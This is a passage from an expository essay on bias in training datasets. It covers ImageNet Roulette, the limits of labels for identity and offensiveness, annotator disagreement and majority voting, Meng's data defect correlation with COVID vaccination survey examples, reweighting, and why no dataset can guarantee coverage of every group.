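Crawford and Paglen trained a model only on ImageNet's photographs of people and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, so that people could see the dataset's categories. The program drew a box around each face in an uploaded picture and attached the label its model rated most likely. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reported that it went viral in September 2019. White users tended to get absurd job descriptions, and one journalist was labelled both a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant". People of colour reported being labelled with racist slurs.

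Five days after the exhibition opened, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,000 images of people. The artwork may not have prompted the decision, since the team said its review had been running for a year and did not mention the project in its statement. Crawford and Paglen took the tool offline after 27 September. They welcomed the removal but doubted that this kind of cleaning would resolve the deeper problem.

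The tool showed that a model will learn an insulting category as readily as any other. It couldn't show how often this happened in products, because most developers used the smaller version of ImageNet, which has only three categories of people.

### Three kinds of label

Crawford and Paglen found a photograph in ImageNet of a child wearing sunglasses, labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". The same picture could have been labeled "sunglasses", or given a label for the child's gender or ancestry. These labels differ a good deal in whether they can be wrong and who would know.

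| Label | Is there a fact to get wrong? | Who can report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing sunglasses | Yes, and the photograph shows it | Anyone who looks carefully |
| Gender | Yes, but the photograph may not show it | The person pictured |
| Ancestry | Yes, in the family's history | The person pictured, as far as they know it |
| Race as others see it | Yes, a fact about the observers | A sample of observers |
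| Associate professor | Yes, in the employer's records | The person or the university |
| Philanthropist | Partly | Records can show the gifts, but nobody can settle how much giving is enough |
| Loser | No | Nobody |

The argument that people have no single correct label fails for visible features such as sunglasses. Annotators make mistakes about sunglasses and may need a rule for a pair pushed up on the forehead, but a second look usually settles the matter, so the ordinary ways of correcting labels work.

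The argument rules out correcting errors about identity by studying the photograph more closely, but not by asking the person. The same is true of many roles. ImageNet had separate categories for assistant and associate professors. Their rank isn't visible in their faces, but a university could easily have sorted the photographs correctly.

Labels that judge character cannot be cleaned at all, because cleaning means moving labels closer to the truth, and there is no truth about which children are losers. A dataset builder can delete the category or record that a particular person made the judgement, which is a different claim that can be checked.

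### Lyons's objections

The most detailed criticism of the essay is *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) by Michael Lyons, a professor of image arts and science. Lyons discloses that he helped to create JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women that the essay uses to explain its three layers, and says that he sympathises with the essay's aims.

Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE's purpose was to teach machines to recognise emotions, and that its makers assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her feelings. Lyons replies that his team took the photographs in 1996 to test a model of how people perceive facial expressions. The team described the expressions as posed and never claimed that they revealed feelings. Lyons and a computer vision researcher later used the pictures to train software, as did many others, but the team had not made the set for that purpose. He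 adds that the psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six universally recognised expressions but never held that there were only six emotions.

He also objects to Crawford and Paglen showing the women's pictures at public exhibitions without asking them. The women had consented to scientific use. Visitors' photographs of the displays spread online, and Getty Images offered one that clearly showed a woman's face for sale until Lyons persuaded the agency to take it down.

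Some of this led to changes. The essay later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, and *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) records that the editor removed a figure over copyright and consent concerns. The sentence about JAFFE's purpose was also removed.

The complaint about consent is serious, particularly because Crawford and Paglen criticise ImageNet's builders for using people's photographs without permission. But it doesn't affect whether someone's identity can be determined from their face. The errors about JAFFE and Ekman undermine an example but not the premises. Lyons's stronger objection is that the essay lumps together scraped collections and sets that researchers designed and photographed themselves. If a woman posed an angry face, "posed as angry" can be a true label whatever she was feeling, and the researchers were there to see her pose. So careful dataset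 builders can get very close to error-free labels if they label only what they are in a position to know.

### Gender guessed from faces

Much commercial and academic work has labelled things that the labeller could not know. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed 58 papers on gender recognition software, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading pattern recognition outlets. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as something to read from the body. The last two figures are lower partly because many papers never raised the subject. In one paper, the developers found a photograph labelled "female" and suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they did not consider that the person might be transgender.

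*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) measured how often services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft misclassified people's gender. It tested them on 2,450 clear photographs of single faces from Instagram, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender.

| Hashtag on the photograph | Average share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% |
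| #man | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% |

The low figure for trans men and the zero have different causes. Accuracy on trans men ranged from 61.7% at Amazon to 76.0% at Clarifai, and Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too narrow a range of men. If they are right, more varied photographs would help, as supporters of repair or of larger collections would expect. The zero occurred because the services could return only "male" or "female". Even a service that classified every man and woman correctly would be right about only 1,400 of the 2,450 photographs, or 57%, and more training data could not raise that figure.

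The test is limited because a hashtag is a rough form of self-description, some of the people who wrote #man may also be trans, the services date from 2019, and the equal numbers per hashtag don't reflect the population. Keyes argues that an error rate that falls disproportionately on one group is discrimination, even if the group is small and every classifier makes some mistakes. In datasets, this problem is called label bias. Keyes adds that these mistakes fall on people who already face them constantly from other people.

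One remedy is to stop labelling gender. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), the researchers wanted companies to label visible things instead, such as "long hair" or "make-up", which annotators can get right. But a model may still infer gender from make-up, and an auditor with no record of anyone's gender can't check whether the model does worse on women. Buolamwini and Gebru had to sort people into groups to find the gap in face analysis. Asking people about themselves, as FHIBE's makers did for pronouns and ancestry, keeps such checks possible. It is hard to imagine anyone asking the billions of people in a web crawl, and some of them would have good reason not to answer.

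### One set of racial names, several meanings

Datasets can disagree about people's race even when their categories match. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four face datasets that researchers use to test software for fairness. All four sort people into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, or close equivalents. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn the rules the annotators had followed, and then gave the same faces to all four classifiers.

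The classifier trained on a collection called BFW matched 90.3% of BFW's labels but on average only 72.2% of the labels in the other three collections. For FairFace, a more varied collection, the drop was much smaller, from 85.7% to 81.0%. Khan and Fu also measured agreement between the classifiers using Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement). It averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White.

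They then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups.

| Ethnic group | Agreement between the four classifiers |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 0.35 |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they range widely. Khan and Fu think the classifiers agree on people who fit a stereotype. The gap between Gambians and Ethiopians suggests the high agreement on Black faces comes from datasets that include only a narrow selection of Black people. A team that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident about the groups whose faces varied least in its data.

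The classifiers might also have disagreed because each had seen different faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In all but one collection, the three classifiers agreed with each other slightly more than classifiers trained on different whole collections did, though they had seen far fewer faces. The average differences were only 0.02 to 0.07, so this is modest evidence that the annotators followed different rules. The disagreements also recurred for the same individuals across many of their photographs, which random errors would not produce.

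Two countries could classify the same person as different races without officials in either country making a mistake. Crawford and Paglen recall that apartheid South Africa classified people by "appearance and general acceptance or repute" and reclassified some of them several times, while the American "one-drop" rule classified anyone with a single African ancestor as Black.

Datasets may still need to include race. Khan and Fu cite the argument that people suffer or benefit from the race that others believe them to be, so a study of discrimination may need that information. Dataset builders should then make clear that the label records what observers in a certain place thought. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, similarly urge dataset builders to explain the history of their racial and gender categories and their own position in applying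 them.

### Who decides that a message is offensive

Labels for offensive language are similarly difficult because they depend on a reader's reaction. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and racist 15 social media posts were, and to answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless messages in African American English, and five were harmless but contained swearing.

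People who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs gave the prejudiced posts lower ratings for racism. The correlation was −0.57, which is strong for this kind of research, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. The correlation between political conservatism and the ratings was −0.44. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, and the correlation with racist beliefs was weaker but also negative.

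White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected White annotators to take more offence. Annotators who scored higher for racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). In the second study, conservative annotators rated such posts as both more offensive and more racist. This offers a partial explanation of why detectors flag African American English too often. Recruiting more Black annotators, the obvious remedy, may change little if beliefs matter more than race. However, only 13% of the first study's 641 annotators were Black, so it could have missed a small difference between Black and White annotators.

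A model may reflect the judgments of some annotators more than those of others. Sap and colleagues compared annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On prejudiced posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$), and the researchers call this part of their study a pilot.

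These findings support the view that a toxicity label reflects the person who supplied it. They are harder to reconcile with the stronger view that every label is equally good. If someone rates a racist post as harmless because they share its prejudice, a researcher can learn something about the rater, but a platform need not give that opinion much weight when it writes its rules.

### How a majority vote hides a minority

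Dataset builders usually handle disagreement by asking several annotators and keeping the majority's answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of research on annotation, describes this practice as one of the main places where discrimination occurs, because it treats minority views as noise.

Suppose that 40% of the people who might annotate a message find it offensive and 60% don't, and that a builder picks $n$ of them at random, where $n$ is odd. The vote returns "offensive" if more than half of those picked hold the minority view, which happens with probability

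$$P(n)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{\,n-k}.$$

With five annotators, the chances that exactly three, four or five find it offensive are 23.0%, 7.7% and 1.0%, or about 32% in total. If the builder keeps the share of annotators who said "offensive" instead of taking a vote, the last column of the table gives the typical distance (one standard error) between that share and the true 40%.

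| Annotators | Chance that the vote returns the minority's view | Typical error in the recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 49 points |
| 5 | 32% | 22 points |
| 21 | 17% | 11 points |
| 101 | 2% | 5 points |

Spending more on annotators makes the minority's view almost vanish from the voted labels, while the recorded share gets steadily closer to the truth.

Majority voting became standard because it corrects random labeling errors when a question has a factual answer. For example, if annotators are asked whether somebody is wearing sunglasses, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 annotators will be right 98% of the time. When there is no factual answer, more votes entrench the majority's interpretation, and no one can tell from the vote alone that this has happened.

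The result also depends on who signs up to annotate. If the people who find the message offensive make up 40% of the population but only 10% of the annotators, a majority vote of five annotators labels it offensive about 1% of the time.

### Keeping the disagreement

Perspectivism is the practice of recording who gave which label and treating the differences as information. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which may give annotators different weights but still ends with one label, from a strong form, which keeps the whole distribution of labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on language data, finds that the field is moving towards predicting distributions.

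A model can use the extra information in two main ways. With soft labels, it learns the proportion of annotators who chose each answer, so a comment that two of three annotators call sexist has a target of two-thirds. In the strict perspectivist approach, it learns to predict each annotator's answer separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests a compromise that groups annotators by how often they agree, which avoids assuming that everyone of the same race or gender thinks alike.

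The most recent test, *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), used 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, each labeled for sexism by three native speakers of its dialect. Models made more mistakes on comments that had divided the annotators. Training small models on soft labels brought their predictions closer to the annotators' labels on those comments, but further from them on comments where everyone had agreed. The models couldn't reliably predict which comments people would disagree about, whether they were trained on soft labels or made separate predictions for each annotator.

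Three annotators may be too few to reveal disagreement. If 40% of people find a comment sexist, three people chosen at random will all give the same answer 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$), so many divisive comments appear unanimous in the data.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that models with similar accuracy scores can make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored fairly close to the small Arabic models that the researchers had trained for the task. But it flagged too many harmless comments about gender, such as religious advice on modest dress, while the small models missed implied sexism. A platform that chose between them by overall score would not know how its choice affected whose comments it wrongly removed.

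Even this dataset had to leave some readers out. In a first trial, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted any annotator who lived in the right country, and some people's answers differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to be citizens who were born in the country and lived there. That rule makes sense for studying how Egyptians in Egypt judge Egyptian comments, but it excludes immigrants and Egyptians abroad, who also read YouTube comments. All nine final annotators were between 20 and 31, and each group of three had two men and one woman.

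A dataset that keeps every annotator's label also keeps their mistakes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict disagreement, and one of its four datasets came from a project that tried to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. In a second round, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, and decided which were valid. Annotators can then withdraw a label if they misread a sentence, but keep conflicting labels that have good reasons behind them. This is a workable test of when a label is wrong, even where more than one can be right. However, the exercise took 7,732 judgements in the second round for only 500 pairs of sentences, so nobody is likely to repeat it for a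 web-scale dataset.

Crawford later co-edited Ciston's guide to datasets, which is milder than "Excavating AI" and calls datasets valuable "when handled carefully and critically". One way to do that is to keep annotators' disagreements in the data, although this only postpones the decision. A moderator still has to either delete a comment or leave it up. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe one method, jury learning, that predicts how each annotator would vote and lets the platform choose which panel of annotators to follow. The platform then has to state whose judgement it is using, which it can avoid doing with a majority label.

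## Does a larger sample correct a skewed one?

Letting a platform choose its panel of annotators helps only if the platform knows how they differ from its readers. If it hires ten times as many annotators in the same way, an under-represented group remains just as under-represented. Whole datasets have the same problem, which statisticians call selection bias. It occurs when the chance of entering the dataset depends on the trait being studied.

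A larger sample reduces random error but need not reduce selection bias. In a simple random sample, where everyone has the same chance of selection, four times as many people halve the typical random error. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how selection bias combines with sample size.

### An exact formula for the error

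Suppose a town has ten doctors, four of them women, and a website shows photographs of five of the doctors, one woman and four men. Anyone who relies on the website will estimate that 20% of the town's doctors are women, when the true share is 40%.

To see where the error comes from, give every doctor two numbers. $G$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and $R$ is 1 for a doctor on the website and 0 for one who isn't. Write $E$ for an average over all ten doctors. Then $E(G)=0.4$ is the true share of women and $E(R)=0.5$ is the share of the population in the dataset, called $f$. The product $RG$ is 1 only for a woman on the website, so $E(RG)=0.1$. The website's share of women is $E(RG)/f=0.1/0.5=0.2$, and its error is

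$$\frac{E(RG)}{f}-E(G)=\frac{E(RG)-E(R)E(G)}{f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}.$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)$ is negative if people with the trait are less likely to be in the dataset, positive if they are more likely, and zero if the two are unrelated. A correlation $\rho$ is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so $\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)=\rho\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_G$. Since $R$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sigma_R=\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

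$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_G.$$

Here $\rho$, the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between having the trait and being in the dataset. The second factor depends only on how much of the population the dataset contains, and the third only on how much people differ in the trait. For the town, the three factors are −0.408, 1 and 0.490, and their product is −0.2.

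The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any dataset with correct recorded values, regardless of how the data were collected. But calculating $\rho$ requires the true average from another source, such as an election result or a census, because everyone in the dataset has $R=1$.

### What a small correlation costs

The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the dataset in hand. A random sample of $n$ people from a large population has an average squared error of about $\sigma_G^2/n$. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error, $\rho^2\,\frac{1-f}{f}\,\sigma_G^2$, and solving for $n$ gives

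$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election, using a large online survey with 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. Comparing their stated votes with the results in each state gave an average correlation of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump and about zero for supporting Hillary Clinton. Meng then imagined pooling the campaign's many polls into one dataset with 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With the same correlation of −0.005, its effective size is

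$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{1}{0.005^2}\approx 404.$$

If the race were tied, this dataset would put Trump at about 47.5%. The textbook margin of error for 2.3 million people is about 0.06 points, so the pollster would be almost certain of a wrong answer. A margin based on 400 people would be 5 points, wide enough to include the true 50%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

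Now take an example closer to a training dataset. Suppose 10% of a country's 100 million people speak a minority language at home, and a dataset contains one million people, so $f$ is 1%. The standard deviation of the trait is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9}=0.3$. With a correlation of −0.005, the error is

$$-0.005\times\sqrt{99}\times0.3\approx-0.015,$$

and the dataset's share of speakers is about 8.5%.

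The dataset contains 85,000 speakers of the language, where a proportional one would have 100,000. Each speaker had a 0.85% chance of being included, compared with about 1.02% for everyone else. Speakers were about 16% less likely to be included, a difference few people would call negligible. The correlation between speaking the language and being included looks tiny because 99% of people are missing whatever language they speak, so speaking the language can explain very little of who is included.

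### What happens when the dataset doubles

Suppose the collector now doubles the dataset to two million people. The result depends on what stays the same.

| | One million people | Two million, same correlation | Two million, same relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data defect correlation | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.0071 |
| How much less likely speakers are to enter | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Speakers' share of the dataset (truth: 10%) | 8.5% | 8.95% | 8.5% |
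| Effective sample size | 404 | 816 | 404 |

If the correlation stays at −0.005, the error falls by about 30% and the effective size doubles. But this requires collection to become fairer, with speakers' disadvantage falling from 16% to 12%. If the collector simply carries on as before, the disadvantage stays at 16%, the correlation grows, and the second million people do nothing for the accuracy of the share. In general, if people with a trait are $r$ times as likely to enter as everyone else and make up a share $p$ of the population, their share of the dataset is

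$$\frac{rp}{rp+1-p},$$

which does not depend on the dataset's size.

The assumption in the last column better fits a web crawl that runs longer or visits more pages of the same kind. Doubling the sample still adds 85,000 speakers, which improves coverage, as a larger web collection did for Telugu. However, the share remains as wrong as before.

A bigger dataset does become more accurate if it grows to include most of the population, because the people added must come from those it had missed. Meng compares a survey that approaches a random 1% of the population and gets replies from 60% of them with administrative records that cover 80% of the population. The records give the better average unless the correlation between being included and the value measured is more than about 26 times as large for the records as for the survey. If the records cover only 50%, the limit falls to about 13 times.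 A national wage register can reach such coverage, but a collection of photographs is unlikely to, because 2 billion people are offline. Its builders also seldom name a population to cover.

### Vaccination surveys in the United States and India

The COVID-19 vaccination campaigns offered an unusually good test because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined two very large surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. Carnegie Mellon University ran one with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its users every day and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The US Census Bureau ran the other, with about 75,000.

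By late May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate of the vaccinated share was 70%, compared with the official figure of 53% from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to Harvard (2021). The Census Bureau's estimate was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of only about 1,000 people per round came much closer to the official figures. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the estimate from the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses was no more accurate than one from a random sample of about ten people.

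*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison for the Indian version of the Facebook survey and for an Indian telephone poll by CVoter. The table gives averages for sample size, the two vaccination shares and the error, and medians for the last two rows. All the estimates include the surveys' own corrections.

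| | Facebook, US | Axios-Ipsos, US | Facebook, India | CVoter, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per week or round | 250,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 2,700 |
| Official vaccinated share | 39.6% | 39.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Survey's estimate | 51.2% | 35.6%* | 71.4% | 48.9% |
| Average error, in points | 11.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 14.3 |
| Data defect correlation | 0.0079 | 0.0000 | 0.0040 | 0.0005 |
| Effective sample size | 15 | 859 | 2 | 9 |

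*The Axios-Ipsos poll ran on fewer dates, so its average isn't directly comparable with the official average in the row above. Its error is calculated using only matching dates.

The 25,000 responses a week in India were only as informative as a random sample of two people. CVoter's telephone poll did better with about a ninth as many responses, but its effective sample size was still only nine. CVoter had drawn its sample at random, but the people who answered still seem to have differed from those who didn't.

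The Indian Facebook survey had a smaller correlation than the American one and a much larger error. The share formula suggests that selection bias was worse in India, although Yang, Dempsey and colleagues conclude the opposite from the correlations. If everyone answered truthfully, the average figures imply that vaccinated people in India were nearly five times as likely as unvaccinated people to count in the weighted sample, compared with about 1.6 times as likely in the United States. India's correlation was smaller because the survey reached a far smaller fraction of the population, just as a 16% disadvantage produced a correlation of only −0.005 in the language example. Comparing correlations between datasets that cover very different fractions of their populations can therefore mislead readers about which one selected people less fairly.

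### The surveyors' reply

In *Big data, big problems*, the Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), respond to an early version of the American study. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination but object to judging it by a single number that applies only to population averages.

The survey's designers had built it to detect sudden changes, such as a rise in symptoms in one county, and needed tens of thousands of responses a day to do this for many places separately. A survey that is always 12 points too high still gives the right change from one week to the next. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues later found good support for this argument. The American survey's median effective sample size was 10,113 for weekly changes in vaccination, compared with 15 for the level of vaccination. The Indian survey's was 1,922 for weekly changes, compared with 2 for the level.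 For the gap between women and men, the American survey's median effective sample size was 1,999, although it put that gap at about 5 points when the official figure was 7.

The average is also a poor guide to how well the survey ranks the states. On 27 March 2021 the survey's ranking agreed only weakly with the official one (0.26 on a scale where 1 means the same order). But the states then had similar vaccination rates, which made them hard to rank. In a simulation by Reinhart and Tibshirani, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking on that date, and more than 70,000 in the first weeks of the vaccination campaign.

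Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that the data defect correlation can rise even when nobody's chance of responding to a survey changes. They imagine a population with two equal groups, the second of which is half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. The first group then supplies 80% of the responses. When 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are vaccinated, the true share is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When those figures later reach 60% and 30%, the true share is 45% and the estimate is 54%. With about 30,000 responses from 250 million adults, the correlation roughly doubles, from 0.0009 to 0.0020.

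The example also slightly weakens their first argument. The survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the truth, so it also exaggerates each week's increase by a fifth. Bradley and colleagues had found that both large surveys showed vaccination rising too steeply. The weekly changes were far more accurate than the levels, but they were still biased.

Reinhart and Tibshirani's most serious objection concerns false answers. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded values are correct, but people may misread a question or say what they think an interviewer wants to hear. Suppose half the population is vaccinated and only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misunderstand the question. The survey gives 50%, and the calculated correlation is zero despite extreme selection. A random sample in which everyone falsely claims to be vaccinated would instead produce a large correlation without any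 selection. Bradley and colleagues treat the correlation as a general index of data quality when answers may be wrong. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that it then doesn't show which fault to correct.

Evidence from Germany suggests that false answers helped inflate survey estimates of vaccination. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared 34 survey estimates for people aged 18 to 59 with official figures and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most estimates from July 2021 onwards were too high, including many from random samples. Von Glasenapp attributes this partly to people who were keen on vaccination being more willing to respond, and partly to unvaccinated people claiming to have had the vaccine. An earlier German experiment also supports the second explanation. The official figures may have been somewhat low.

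In a training dataset, a false answer corresponds to a wrong label. The share of women among images labelled "doctor" can be too low because photographs of women doctors are missing, or because somebody labelled them "nurse". Meng's identity describes the first fault. An auditor who calculates a correlation from the final share will mix both faults. Adding more photographs of women doctors won't help much if half of them get the wrong label.

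### Frequencies and predictions

The identity applies most directly to the frequencies that a model learns. Suppose 40% of doctors are women, but women make up only 25% of the doctors in a collection of captioned photographs. An image generator that reproduced the proportions in its training data would draw a woman for a quarter of requests for "a doctor", whether it had trained on a million such photographs or a billion.

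Real models follow their data fairly closely. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find people in a web collection of 400 million image-text pairs and label almost 200 million of those people by perceived gender. They then counted how often men and women appeared with particular categories in the captions. A linear fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the collection. This is a correlation, and the rest of the bias must have other sources, but learned frequencies probably contribute substantially. Girrbach and colleagues also cite two studies in which a collection of 2 billion pairs led to more bias than the one with 400 million.

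Many models instead predict something about a person from that person's features. Meng leaves this harder problem to a later paper. A skewed dataset need not spoil such predictions. Suppose 20% of adults went to college, but 80% of survey respondents did. Among adults who went to college, 80% are vaccinated, compared with 50% of everyone else.

| | Population | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share who went to college | 20% | 80% |
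| Vaccinated, among those who went to college | 80% | 80% |
| Vaccinated, among everyone else | 50% | 50% |
| Vaccinated overall | 56% | 74% |

The survey's average is 18 points too high. But a model trained on the survey to predict vaccination from education would still learn the correct rates for the two groups, 80% and 50%, if the survey included enough people from each.

This works because, within each education group, vaccinated and unvaccinated people were equally likely to respond. If vaccinated people were more likely to respond in both groups, the two rates would also be wrong, and Meng's identity would apply separately inside each group. A dataset of photographs can be skewed within a group in the same way. Suppose 30% of the women who wear scrubs in a hospital are doctors and the rest are nurses, but only 15% of those in the dataset are doctors. A model with no other information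 will give a new woman in scrubs a 15% chance of being a doctor. These frequencies matter much less when the picture clearly shows whether she is a doctor or a nurse.

### Reweighting

The usual correction for a skewed sample is reweighting, which counts each person from an under-represented group more than once and each person from an over-represented group less than once. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the dataset. In the education example, people who went to college get a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and everyone else gets $0.8/0.2=4$. The weighted average is then

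$$0.8\times0.25\times80\%+0.2\times4\times50\%=56\%,$$

which is correct. During training, a developer can do much the same by making a model's mistakes on some examples count for more, or by repeating those examples.

Even when reweighting works, it makes estimates less precise, because a few people stand in for many and their individual quirks affect the result more. When the weights average 1, a standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of responses divided by one plus the variance of the weights. That variance is 2.25 here, so 1,000 weighted responses are about as precise as 308 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't restore a group that has nobody in the dataset.

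The larger difficulty is that the figure of 20% for people who went to college came from outside the survey. No one could tell from the responses alone that the true figure isn't 80%. A census can supply figures for age, sex and education, but many traits that affect who responds have no official count. Bradley and colleagues point out that there is no agreed benchmark for how many Americans support each party, although party allegiance was closely tied to vaccination.

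Collectors must also put each person in the right group. Facebook weighted its Indian responses by age and gender, but men still made up 66% of the sample after weighting, compared with 52% of Indian adults. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues suggest that the gender on a Facebook profile was often wrong, because Indians often share accounts or deliberately misstate their gender. Facebook did not weight by education, and people who had been to college made up 74% of the sample both before and after weighting, compared with 13% of Indian adults.

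CVoter weighted its sample on a longer list of traits, including education, income and rural residence. The weighted sample matched the census almost exactly on age, gender, education and rural residence, but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Weighting assumes that the people who responded in each group resemble those who didn't. If they differ in their trust in doctors or the government, for example, a perfect match on the listed traits won't remove the error. Weighting also had a limited effect on the German results, where it made 18 of 23 estimates for younger adults more accurate but reduced the average error only from 11 points to 9.

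Outside knowledge of a closely related trait can help much more. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues wanted to estimate how many Americans were unwilling to have the vaccine, a number nobody had counted. They used the Axios-Ipsos poll to estimate how unwillingness varied with vaccination, then combined this with the official vaccination figures to correct the Facebook survey. The survey's median error fell from 13 points to 1, and its effective size rose from 13 to 7,896. The real gain may be smaller, because the check is partly circular: the estimates treated as the truth were based on the same small poll.

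Builders of web-scale datasets seldom have comparable information. For photographs of doctors, medical registers in some countries could supply the true share of women, but someone would still have to decide which countries the dataset should represent, and software would have to guess who in the photographs is a woman. For accents, disabilities or family customs, there may be no register. A small random survey could provide some of these figures, and Meng recommends giving such sources far more weight than their size suggests. Builders could then use data from a few thousand carefully chosen people to weight millions of scraped examples, but only for traits that the survey asked about and that someone can identify in the scraped data.

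## Can any dataset guarantee that every group is covered?

Reweighting can make a small group count for more, but it does nothing for a group with nobody in the dataset. A builder might therefore want to promise that no such group exists. Put strictly, the promise is that the dataset contains at least some fixed number of examples of every group of people. The case against it has six parts:

1. Every attribute added to the description of a person multiplies the number of groups.
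2. A random sample can miss a rare group by chance.
3. Statistical methods can estimate how much a sample has missed, but not whom.
4. Nobody has a list of the whole population to check a web crawl against.
5. Some people and events leave no record to collect.
6. Collecting examples deliberately costs too much at the scale of a web dataset.

Guaranteeing that a dataset covers every group is expensive because there are many groups, a sample can miss some of them by chance, and collecting data on each one costs money. For a web crawl, the guarantee is impossible because there is no complete list of groups and no record of which groups the people in the data belong to.

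### How quickly groups multiply

Xiang and colleagues counted the groups in FHIBE, Sony's consent-based test set, for several combinations of attributes. The number of possible groups grows much faster than the number with at least one image.

| Attributes combined | Possible groups | Groups with at least one image |
|---|---|---|
| Age and pronouns | 30 | 23 |
| Age, pronouns and skin tone | 180 | 92 |
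| Age, pronouns and ancestry | 600 | 322 |
| All four | 3,600 | 1,234 |

Each additional yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a person wears glasses, doubles the number of possible groups. Adding ten attributes would make about 3.7 million groups, and adding 22 would make 15 billion, more than the number of people alive. Most of those groups would have no members anywhere. "Every group" therefore can't mean every combination of attributes, and the dataset's builder has to say how large a group must be to count.

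Checking each attribute separately misses gaps in how attributes combine. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counted how often visible features appear within each category of several image datasets. In CUB, a set of bird photographs, 53.9% of possible species-feature pairs had no training examples. Some of these gaps are probably correct, because a species may never have a particular wing colour, but the count doesn't distinguish them from real omissions.

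The gaps are more worrying in Derm7pt, a set of images of skin lesions. For about a third of the pairs of a diagnosis and a clinical sign, fewer than 5% of the images with that diagnosis showed the sign. Ahammed and colleagues found that models formed weaker internal representations of pairs with few examples, and that removing examples of a pair weakened its representation further.

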